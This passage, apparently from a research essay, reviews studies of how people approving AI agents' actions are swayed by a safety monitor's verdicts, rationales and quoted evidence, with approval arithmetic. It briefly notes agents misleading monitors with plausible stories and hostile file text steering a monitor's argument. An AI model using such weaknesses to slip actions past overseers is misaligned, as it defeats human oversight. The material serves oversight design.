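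The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. An initial judgement can itself become an anchor, and people may stick to it for the same reasons that others stick to a verdict they see first. The radiologists may also have felt that they had finished with the case. Fogliato and colleagues point to the effort of reopening a decision one has just made.

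This could be a serious problem for agent approvals. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 800 dangerous commands that its classifier would have blocked. If they had seen the classifier's objection only after answering, and had then changed 5% of those answers, they would have stopped 40 more commands, and their refusal rate would have risen from 13.6% to only about 17%. The share of changed answers might be much higher than 5%, because a tester who clicked "allow" without reading is less committed to her answer than a radiologist who has studied an X-ray. But judging first can't do much good if people ignore the objection they see afterwards.

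Judging first did not noticeably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual speeds varied so much that a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Still, those who judged first rated the AI's help with their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They called the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. They also seemed less keen to use it in their daily work, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

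Showing the AI's result first had another possible advantage. When radiologists who had seen it first noticed a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had judged first. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. The lack of a flag apparently made some of them doubt themselves enough to ask. An approver who has already committed to an answer may likewise be less inclined to consult the colleague who knows whether the report is confidential.

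When people do switch, they may have looked again or simply given in. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents assessed mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They said they sometimes changed a category because the AI had drawn attention to something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A monitor's developer could ask approvers why they switched each time, since a switch rate alone doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

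### Judging first with dozens of prompts a day

An approver who gets forty prompts a day would probably have time to judge each one before seeing the monitor's verdict. This would take eight minutes a day at 12 seconds per prompt, which is about how long people spent in Yan's filtered group. Making her wait 30 seconds for each verdict would add 20 minutes, which she would probably spend doing something else.

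It is less certain that the approver would keep making a real judgement. Buçinca's participants had to choose from about ten ingredients, which is hard to do without looking at the picture, but an approver can answer "allow" in a fraction of a second. If she does so by habit, judging first only adds a click, and her careless first answer may make her less willing to listen to the monitor. Asking her to say whether the report will go to a company server or a public site, or to answer "I don't know", would at least require her to find the destination. Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Fogliato and colleagues tested this kind of question.

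Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. For an agent, those might include permanent deletions, large payments and publication outside the company. But the X-ray results suggest that judging first may make less difference when the stakes are high. Radiologists agreed with the AI's flags on critical findings 67% of the time when they saw the flag first and 65% when they judged first, compared with 76% and 65% on other findings. Perhaps they already took care over critical findings, so changing the order could improve little. Anthropic's testers did not take such care over dangerous commands, so they might have benefited more from judging first.

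The choice of which actions to send to an approver can also reveal the verdict. In a system like Claude Code's auto mode, most prompts appear because the monitor has flagged an action, so an approver can guess the verdict before reading the prompt. Hiding the verdict would then achieve little. A company could instead require approvers to give a first judgement on every action of certain types, such as all permanent deletions, whatever the monitor's verdict. Approvers would see more harmless actions, but being asked for a judgement would no longer reveal the verdict.

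## Rationales that persuade whether or not they are right

The flight simulator and code review experiments do not show how adding a reason to a verdict affects people's decisions. A researcher can test this by giving two groups the same verdicts, some of them wrong, on the same cases and showing the reasons to only one group. That group should follow more of the right verdicts and fewer of the wrong ones if the reasons are informative, but more of both if they are merely persuasive.

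### Telling persuasion from better judgement

Suppose a monitor assesses 100 actions and gets 80 right. Approvers who see only its verdicts follow 70% of the right verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones. They decide correctly on 62 actions, following 56 right verdicts and rejecting 6 wrong ones. If the monitor adds a persuasive rationale and approvers then follow 85% of each, they decide correctly on 71 actions.

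Their accuracy has risen by nine points, but they have become no better at spotting the monitor's mistakes and now repeat 17 of the 20, up from 14. They would have done better by leaving every decision to the monitor, which was right 80 times. If a rationale instead led them to follow 90% of the right verdicts and only 40% of the wrong ones, they would decide correctly on 84 actions, four more than the monitor.

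More generally, let q be the share of verdicts that are right, r the share of right verdicts that people follow, and w the share of wrong verdicts that they follow. Their accuracy is then

qr + (1 − q)(1 − w).

If a rationale raises both r and w by the same amount d, accuracy changes by (2q − 1)d. Persuasion alone therefore improves accuracy whenever the monitor is right more than half the time, and a researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the rationale had improved people's judgment. The gap between r and w is a better measure of judgment, because it widens only if people get better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

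Some experiments can't measure that gap. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, and acknowledges that agreeing with wrong advice has different implications.

### Purpose statements in phone permission requests

People were approving what software does on their phones long before AI agents existed. When an app requests someone's location or contacts, the phone shows a prompt, and the developer can add a sentence explaining the purpose. The developer usually wants the person to say yes, so this sentence resembles an agent's account of its own command more than an independent monitor's rationale. Still, the person reading it is in much the same position as an approver, because they want to get on with a task and have little interest in the prompt.

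Tan and colleagues tested the reasons apps give for requesting access in 2014, soon after iPhones began to show them. They showed 772 smartphone users requests for six kinds of access, including location. *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026) reports that people granted more requests when a reason was present, regardless of its content. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on how apps explain their requests, cites research that found a 12% increase. If all reasons work equally well, people can't be using their content to separate reasonable requests from unreasonable ones.

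In *Explanation Beats Context*, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) also studied timing. They built mock-ups of 30 apps and collected about 1,800 permission decisions from 473 people. Some requests appeared as soon as the app opened, and others appeared when the person used the feature that needed access. A standard rationale led people to grant a larger share of requests, and the effect was stronger for requests made when the app opened. This is probably because someone who has just tapped a camera button already knows why the app needs the camera. An approver who returns from other work to find a prompt also has little context, so a rationale might influence her more than it would someone who had been watching the agent.

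The rationale also made people feel better about their decisions, including about whether they had enough information. But that feeling is weak evidence that they were well informed. Elbitar and colleagues examined 2,569 permission requests in real apps and found that only 16% came with a rationale. About half of those rationales contained no information beyond the fact that the app required the permission.

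Berke and Johnson's own experiment, with 2,579 Android users, found that the reason given for a location request had no detectable effect on whether people refused it. Each person answered requests from a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-hailing app. Some requests gave no reason, some gave an informative one, some mentioned advertising, and some gave an empty one ("Your location is needed for app functionality"). The app did make a difference. The wallpaper app had no need for people's location, and 42.9% refused it, compared with 16.9% for the news app and 2.4% for the ride-hailing app.

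The simplest explanation is that most people did not read the reasons. Immediately after the ride-hailing request, only 32% could identify the stated reason. Berke and Johnson found no effect among the 829 people who could, but they were able to check this only for the ride-hailing app, which nearly everyone approved anyway, so there were almost no refusals for a reason to prevent.

The results conflict on whether reasons raise approval. By 2026 people had seen these prompts for more than a decade, and may have learned to skip the sentence that had influenced Tan's participants when it was new. But what the reason said made no difference in either experiment, which is discouraging for anyone designing an approval prompt. An approver may be reassured by a line such as "Run the test suite" above a command, or may ignore it, without its content affecting her decision.

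App developers have an incentive to give persuasive reasons even when those reasons are false. Many of the 323 Android developers surveyed in *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason* expected that requiring apps to give a reason would lead more users to grant access, and a recurring worry was that apps would give dishonest reasons. A monitor doesn't gain from approval as a developer does, but its rationale may still repeat the agent's framing.

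### Explanations for answers that people could check

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, came close to the ideal test. They recruited 1,626 people online, of whom about 100 completed each version of each task. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, and others answered 20 reasoning questions from the American law school entrance exam. An AI recommended an answer every time. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation.

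For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the exam questions, one of the researchers wrote an argument of at most two sentences for each option, including the wrong ones. These arguments are much closer to a monitor's rationale than the highlights are, because people who received a wrong answer also received a competent case for it.

Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. But on the beer reviews and the exam questions, explanations for the AI's answer made people agree with it more often whether it was right or wrong, so they did better when it was right and worse when it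 was wrong.

The confidence figure was hard to improve on because it was already a good guide to where the AI might be wrong. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. A monitor's risk level, such as "high risk", describes only how much damage an action could do, and an approver also needs to know how likely the monitor is to be wrong about that risk.

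Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive explanation, which added the case for the second-best answer only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on the uncertain cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting the AI's answer was presumably not enough if they couldn't work out the right one. Even so, on beer reviews, 70% called the AI useful when it came with adaptive explanations written by a researcher, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence. A company that surveyed its approvers about a new rationale might likewise hear that it was useful and learn little about their decisions.

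### Fraud analysts who approve or decline purchases

The people in those experiments were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. Two other experiments, at a large online retailer, involved professionals whose ordinary job resembles an approver's. A model scores every purchase for fraud risk. The retailer's system automatically approves purchases with low scores and declines those with very high ones, and analysts mostly decide the uncertain cases in between. The explanations were lists, not sentences, and showed the six factors that contributed most to the score, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it.

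In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three analysts reviewed purchases for fraud. Half the purchases were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The analysts were right on 62.0% of 200 purchases when they saw only the transaction details, and on 51.0% of another 200 when they also saw a risk score. When explanations were added, they were right on 56.5% to 59.7%, depending on the explanation method, with 300 purchases for each method. The improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

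Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts in a more realistic setting. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real work, and the analysts could pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 purchases. Two conditions used placebo explanations, one with factors picked at random and one with factors that could not matter, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

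| What analysts saw | Fraud caught | Legitimate purchases declined | Revenue lost through mistakes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Details and risk score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Details, score and genuine explanation (three methods) | 38–41% | 8–12% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 seconds |
| Details, score and random factors | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
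| Details, score and irrelevant factors | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

This time, analysts wrongly declined fewer purchases and worked faster when they had the score. They were faster largely because they escalated fewer cases, each of which counted as ten extra minutes. The genuine explanations slowed them down again without improving any measure of their decisions, and the placebo explanations performed about as well.

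Analysts tended to decline fewer purchases when an explanation was on the screen, and the share of fraud they caught fell from 49% to 39%. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent purchases, so that drop amounts to roughly eight cases and could be due to chance. The order of the conditions may also have contributed. The analysts always worked with the details first, then the score, then the explanations, and their approval rate rose steadily from 72% to 86%, so they may simply have become more lenient as they went on.

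The two experiments produced conflicting results about the score, and neither gives solid evidence that explanations helped. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expected fraud to be uncommon may have judged badly when half the purchases were fraudulent. The later experiment is the better guide to agent approvals, where dangerous actions are even rarer. But a mid-range score is not a clear recommendation, so these experiments are better evidence on whether a list of factors helps people judge a difficult case than on whether a reason makes them follow a wrong recommendation.

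The explanations did make the analysts feel more certain. They were certain of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27% to 36% with genuine explanations. In an approval system, that extra certainty could itself do harm if it stopped someone from asking a colleague, although the analysts did not escalate significantly fewer cases.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with a similar lack of benefit. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the scan behind its prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. These are overall averages, so they could hide the pattern that Bansal and colleagues found, in which a gain when the AI is right offsets a loss when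 it is wrong. Highlighting also shows a surgeon where to look without arguing for a conclusion, so it may be less persuasive than prose.

### Written arguments from language models

Language models can write a fluent paragraph about the case at hand, as a monitor does. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which players use facts from Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool others. Each worker judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help, with 16 workers assigned to each kind.

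One group got no help, and another got ten passages from Wikipedia. The third got a short, one-sided explanation, generated by GPT-3.5 from the same passages, that stated whether the claim was true. The fourth got two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, with no overall verdict. The last group got both the passages and the one-sided explanation. The verdict in the one-sided explanation was right for 78% of the claims. The table splits the claims by whether that verdict was right.

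| Help | Workers correct when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Workers correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Workers who had no help and never saw GPT-3.5's verdicts reached the same verdict as the model in 61% of the cases where it was right and 51% of those where it was wrong. Among workers shown the one-sided explanation, those figures were 87% and 65%. The explanation therefore persuaded people in both cases, but more often when the model was right, which suggests that they could tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so they did not seem to examine them very differently. Many said that an explanation looked convincing,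 particularly when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they trusted the model because they knew nothing about the topic.

The experiment had no group that saw only the verdict, so some of this movement might have happened without any explanation. It was also small, with each group making only about 70 judgements on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

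When people saw an explanation of both sides instead of one, their accuracy rose by 21 points on the claims that GPT-3.5 had got wrong and fell by 14 points on those it had got right. At those rates, two-sided explanations improve overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. In the earlier example, only 17% of a good monitor's blocks were correct, so an approver there might do much better with the case for and against the action than with the monitor's objection alone. Nobody has tested this on agent approvals, and 21 and 14 points are rough estimates from a different task.

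Two-sided explanations can also mislead, because a model can invent support for the wrong side. One false claim in the experiment was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for games won. GPT-3.5 repeated this ranking in its argument for the claim and correctly ranked him fifth in its argument against, citing Wikipedia both times. A reader who could not check had to choose between the arguments by their style. In 41.8% of their accounts of these decisions, people said they had compared how strong the two arguments seemed.

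Newer models are better at arguing for both true and false conclusions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The models moved average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than the one that argued against it.

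Truth did have some advantages. Arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments. Approving an action also differs from discussing a conspiracy theory, because an approver can often look up the disputed fact and a monitor's developer does not instruct it to mislead. But these models argued for a false conclusion because someone had instructed them to, and hostile text in a file might be able to get a monitor that reads it to do the same.

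### When a bad reason exposes a bad verdict

A wrong verdict can be easier to reject when it comes with a reason, because the reason may contradict it. One true claim in Si's experiment was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called the claim false, then wrote that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One worker noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim, and answered correctly.

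When workers who had only the one-sided explanation correctly overruled it, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself, which 40.7% of their accounts mentioned. An approver could notice a similar contradiction if a monitor wrote, "Unsafe: the agent is sending the file to the company's own drive." But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and stronger models probably contradict themselves less often. If so, the remaining wrong rationales will be coherent, and approvers will need another way to catch them.

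Knowing the subject can help people resist a wrong explanation. In Bansal and colleagues' test on book reviews, people who saw the AI's explanation did about 5% better when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people judged correctly without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious errors and learned to rely on it less. Participants also found out after every review whether they had been right. People who approve agents' actions seldom get such feedback, since an upload that exposes a customer's password may look normal for months.

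Approvers can also check a monitor's reasons against what they meant by their own request. Suppose a monitor rates overwriting a project's history as "safe" because the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR". The user will know at once that she didn't ask for that. The same reason would be far less useful to a colleague covering for her who hadn't seen the original request.

People's own knowledge can mislead them too. When workers in Si's experiment rejected a correct explanation, they most often relied on a guess or something they thought they knew. One worker remembered a tour of Alcatraz as confirming a false claim about the prison.

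People can also notice a bad reason without acting on it. The fraud analysts rated their information as much worse when the explanation listed random or irrelevant factors, so they evidently saw that something was wrong. Yet they decided much as they did with genuine explanations and did not escalate more cases, possibly because the placebo explanations came with the model's real score, which might still have been informative. An approver who reads a foolish rationale likewise has to decide whether the monitor's judgment of the action is wrong or only its explanation is.

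### Reasons for "safe" and reasons for "unsafe"

When a monitor's verdict is wrong, a persuasive rationale can lead a reviewer to approve a dangerous action or block a harmless one. These mistakes can differ greatly in how serious they are and how often they happen.

Suppose a monitor assesses 100,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe, and, as in the earlier example, flags 83 of the unsafe actions and about 400 harmless ones. If a rationale makes approvers 10 percentage points more likely to follow any verdict, right or wrong, adding rationales only to "unsafe" verdicts will lead them to block about 8 more unsafe actions and about 40 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile if an unsafe action does at least five times as much damage as a needless denial.

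That condition does not always hold. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that a missed fraud cost the retailer three times the value of the purchase, and that a wrongly declined purchase cost 0.8 times its value. The ratio is just under four, so here persuasive warnings would have lost the retailer a little money. The ratio is far higher if the unsafe action is deleting a production database, and then it hardly matters whether the approver understood the warning or simply obeyed it.

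If the monitor adds a rationale to its "safe" verdicts and people review everything it passes, approvers will let through about 2 more unsafe actions and nearly 10,000 more harmless ones. By that count, the rationales help unless an unsafe action is thousands of times worse than a needless denial. But few companies would pay people to review 100,000 actions that a monitor has already passed. They are more likely to require approval for a few types of action, such as permanent deletions or large payments, where an unsafe proposal is more likely and would do more harm.

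The calculation also assumes that a rationale is equally convincing whether the verdict is right or wrong, which may be too optimistic for "safe" verdicts. If a monitor passes an unsafe action because something made the action look harmless or authorised, such as a plausible story from the agent or a misleading file name, the rationale will probably repeat the same misleading evidence. The approver then reads a convincing argument for approving an action she should refuse.

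A reason for judging an action safe is also usually harder to check than a reason for judging it unsafe. "The report contains nothing confidential" is a claim about every line of the report, so the approver can confirm it only by reading the whole thing, which she was hoping the monitor had done.

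## Showing evidence in place of conclusions

An approver can confirm that a destination is public by opening one settings page, which is far less work than reading a whole report. The time and effort that checking takes may explain much of why people follow a monitor that is wrong. If so, showing approvers the facts a monitor found might help them more than showing them an argument for its verdict.

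### When a check is worth making

Suppose that a monitor's verdicts are right in a share q of cases, that a check would expose a share k of its mistakes, and that acting on a mistake costs h. A check is then worth making if it costs less than

(1 − q)kh.

For example, if the monitor is right 98% of the time, a check exposes half of its mistakes, and a mistake takes an hour to repair, then a check is worth up to 36 seconds of the approver's time. She should read a log entry beside the command, but not spend five minutes tracing what a script does. If a mistake would take 100 hours to repair, she should be willing to spend an hour checking.

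In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people roughly weigh effort against benefit when deciding how to use an AI's answer. They can do the task alone, check the answer, or accept it, and accepting it takes almost no effort. They argue that an explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. Many earlier experiments may have found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

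One experiment tested this idea with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people in a pilot study were. Some participants saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

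On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route had no clear effect on how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which had 50 rows and 50 columns, following the route was far less work than solving the maze, and highlighting it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy.

The form of the explanation mattered too. Another group got the route as a list of words ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who saw no route. The words contained the same information, but a reader had to trace them through the maze one step at a time. A monitor's rationale can be hard to check in the same way, even when it is true and complete. An approver who reads "The script sends the data folder to an outside server" still has to find the line that does it.

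In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. That is encouraging, but the experimenters knew where the AI had gone wrong, and a monitor would not know this about its own mistakes.

Paying people more for right answers also helped. In an experiment with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong exits when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. People therefore seem to over-rely partly because they choose not to make the effort to check. An approver may have less reason than these participants to make that effort, because checking takes her own time and someone else may bear the damage.

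### Answers that a person can verify

Mazes are unusual because the route contains everything a person needs to judge the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is why the explanation worked, and that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer.

To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and ask whether people with an AI's explanations did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. By their classification, the explanations allowed verification in five tasks, and people with explanations beat both in all five. They did so in only three of the other 24. In those three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, people also beat both when they had the AI's answer and its confidence without an explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, presumably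 knowing how each study had turned out, so their theory accounts well for past results but the list is a weaker test of it.

Two of their examples show the difference. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes an encyclopedia sentence that says so, the reader doesn't need to check anything else. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights a few words of praise, the reader still has to read the whole review, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. A monitor's evidence can be of either kind. A line from a site's settings that reads "visibility: public" is enough to show that the site is public, but three harmless paragraphs quoted from a report don't show that the rest of it is safe to publish.

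Showing evidence works better for a monitor's objections than for its reassurances, because one quoted line can prove that an action has a problem but not that it has none. Similarly, a valid route through a maze proves that the exit is reachable, but a route that hits a wall doesn't rule out another way through.

The evidence also has to come from a source the reader trusts. To settle whether an upload failed, the reader needs a record such as a log entry written by the operating system, because the agent's own statement that it failed isn't enough.

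Fok and Weld allow that an explanation can help without settling everything. They expect that a highlighted route covering 90% of the way to the exit would still save enough effort to be useful. An approver might likewise benefit from a link to the right folder, even if she then has to look through it.

### Critiques that quote the code

A monitor can also state an opinion and show the reader where to check it. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT quotes part of the code before each comment. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review code either alone or starting from CriticGPT's critique, which they could edit.

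The contractors wrote more complete reviews when they started from a CriticGPT critique than when they worked alone, but they also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints. They reported fewer of these than CriticGPT did by itself, and their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, and they helped mainly by removing some of its false comments. The code reviewers in Tufano's experiment similarly found few problems beyond those in GPT-4's review.

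These contractors were well placed to catch false comments. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. An approver who spends ten seconds on a command would presumably accept more false objections.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the gap arises because CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious answers. Some of it could also be persuasion, since the reviewers who read the critiques also judged whether the problems were real.

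McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more false alarms. They could adjust this balance but did not know which setting was best. A monitor's developer faces the same choice when deciding how many concerns a rationale should list.

### The fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind

Unlike these experiments, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared an AI's evidence with its conclusions on the same cases. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users' questions, and trained fact-checkers had labelled each one.

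An AI rater that searched the web judged the same sentences and was right on 87.7% of them, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. Jain and colleagues ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. They therefore left these sentences to people, as a monitor might pass doubtful cases to an approver, and tested what the AI rater should show them.

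Its output had five parts. The table's examples come from a sample output about whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. The last column suggests a rough equivalent for each part in an approval prompt.

| Part | What raters saw | Equivalent for an agent's upload |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | The AI's search queries, with links and snippets from the pages it found | Everything the monitor looked at |
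| Evidence | Selected word-for-word quotations, such as a database entry giving 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g | The setting that makes the site public |
| Reasoning | The claims in the sentence and an explanation of whether each is accurate | The monitor's argument against the upload |
| Judgements | A verdict on each claim and on the sentence | "Unsafe" |
| Confidence | A level and a percentage, such as "high (95%)" | How likely the verdict is to be right |

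Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated the uncertain sentences. One group had no help from the AI. Another saw only the search results, and a third also saw the evidence. Six groups saw other combinations, from the verdict alone to the complete output. The last group saw a debate, in which one output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not. Everyone could also search the web themselves.

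On the 280 sentences, only the group that saw search results and evidence did significantly better than people working alone. Its members were right 73.3% of the time. For people working alone, the paper gives 69.3% in a figure caption but 67.3% in the statistical results. The lower number also fits the breakdown by whether the AI was right.

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
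|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgements | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(Jain and colleagues do not state the 45%, but the other figures in that row imply it.)

Compared with people working alone, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgements agreed with it about 15 points more often when it was right and about 16 points more often when it was wrong. This is what we would expect if the reasoning persuaded people without informing them. Raters who saw only search results and evidence agreed with the AI 8 points more often when it was right and slightly less often when it was wrong, so they were better at distinguishing its correct judgements from its incorrect ones.

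Raters who saw the AI's confidence along with its reasoning and judgements were right 84% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they still did significantly worse than people working alone, even though the interface had warned them in several places that the AI could be mistaken. Raters who saw only the judgements or only the reasoning also did somewhat worse than people working alone when the AI was wrong, but those differences were not statistically significant. Showing judgements and reasoning together seems to have done the most harm.

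Support for the overall gain is good but not overwhelming. It was the only significant result among nine comparisons with unaided raters, and its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Raters who saw the evidence did significantly better than those who saw the debate or a verdict with its confidence, but not significantly better than the other assisted groups. In a follow-up, 264 people who saw the evidence were similarly accurate (75.1%), but there was no unaided group for comparison and some of the raters had practised in the earlier experiments.

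Raters who were given only search results did little better. They scored 68.7% and spent longer on each sentence than any other group. The AI therefore probably helped by picking out the few quotations that mattered. A link to a full log may help an approver as little as the search results helped these raters.

The debate group had the lowest accuracy, at 64.9%, but the difference from people working alone was not significant. The debate neither helped raters when the AI was right nor hurt them when it was wrong, so they may have ignored it. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides. The two-sided explanations that Si and colleagues tested were much shorter and changed people's answers more.

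### What evidence costs, and when it is worth it

People given selected evidence don't have to search for it, but they still have to read it and decide what it shows. Every kind of help slowed the raters down, and evidence slowed them more than several of the others. In the follow-up, raters completed about 15 sentences an hour, or one every four minutes. At that pace, an approver with forty prompts a day would spend 2 hours and 40 minutes on them. In a study by Si and colleagues, people took 2.5 minutes per claim with Wikipedia passages and one minute with GPT-3.5's explanation. Overall accuracy was about the same. A company would have to reserve this kind of evidence for a few important actions or make it much shorter.

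Paying for accuracy had reduced over-reliance in the mazes, but it did not stop raters from following bad arguments. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and judgements still did much worse than unaided raters offered the same bonus. A larger reward helps little here because a rater can study a wrong argument about an unfamiliar subject and still not see the mistake, whereas anyone who looks closely at a maze can see that a route crosses a wall.

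The results also depend on Jain and colleagues' choice of sentences, which were those on which the AI was least sure. Its verdicts on them were little better than chance, which is when a persuasive argument helps least. At the rates in the table, showing the reasoning and judgements would lead to more correct answers than showing the evidence alone if the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays worked better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident.

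Whether a monitor should show its conclusion may therefore depend on how reliable that conclusion is. In the earlier example, only 17% of the monitor's objections were right. At the same rates, approvers would be right about 67% of the time if they saw the evidence alone and 52% if they saw the full argument. The real gap might be smaller, because approvers would probably learn to discount a monitor that was wrong so often. Hiding the monitor's conclusion could make decisions worse for types of action on which it is nearly always right.

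Jain and colleagues got their best result by keeping the AI's verdicts where it was confident and taking a majority vote of raters shown evidence on the rest. This gave 91.3% accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The vote helped a lot on the uncertain sentences, where individual raters shown evidence were right 75.1% of the time and the majority was right 84.5% of the time. An agent's action usually has only one approver, so there is usually no vote to take.

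### Raters with more practice

The benefit of evidence disappeared in a later round of experiments, where the raters came from the same pool but had more practice at checking facts. Without help, they were right on 74.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the complete output, including the verdict and its confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than raters with no help.

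Practised raters had presumably learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotations added little, but its wrong conclusions could still mislead them. Similarly, a developer who knows her company's servers may gain nothing from being told that a destination is public, but may still accept the monitor's conclusion when it misjudges the risk.

However, these raters' only job was to check sentences, and they had no unfinished task waiting on their answer, so the 74.1% describes people who were checking. Many approvers allow commands without reading them, and even the experts among them then can't use what they know. A short piece of evidence beside the button might help them by showing a fact they could easily have found but would not have looked for. Jain and colleagues could not have detected that benefit, because their unaided raters were already looking.

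### Two suggested answers with explanations

An AI could also offer more than one conclusion, in the hope that people will compare them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's top two answers, each with a brief explanation. The tasks included solving science problems, answering questions about long stories, and judging from transcripts whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The analysis covered 122 questions chosen from those where the model's confidence was lowest.

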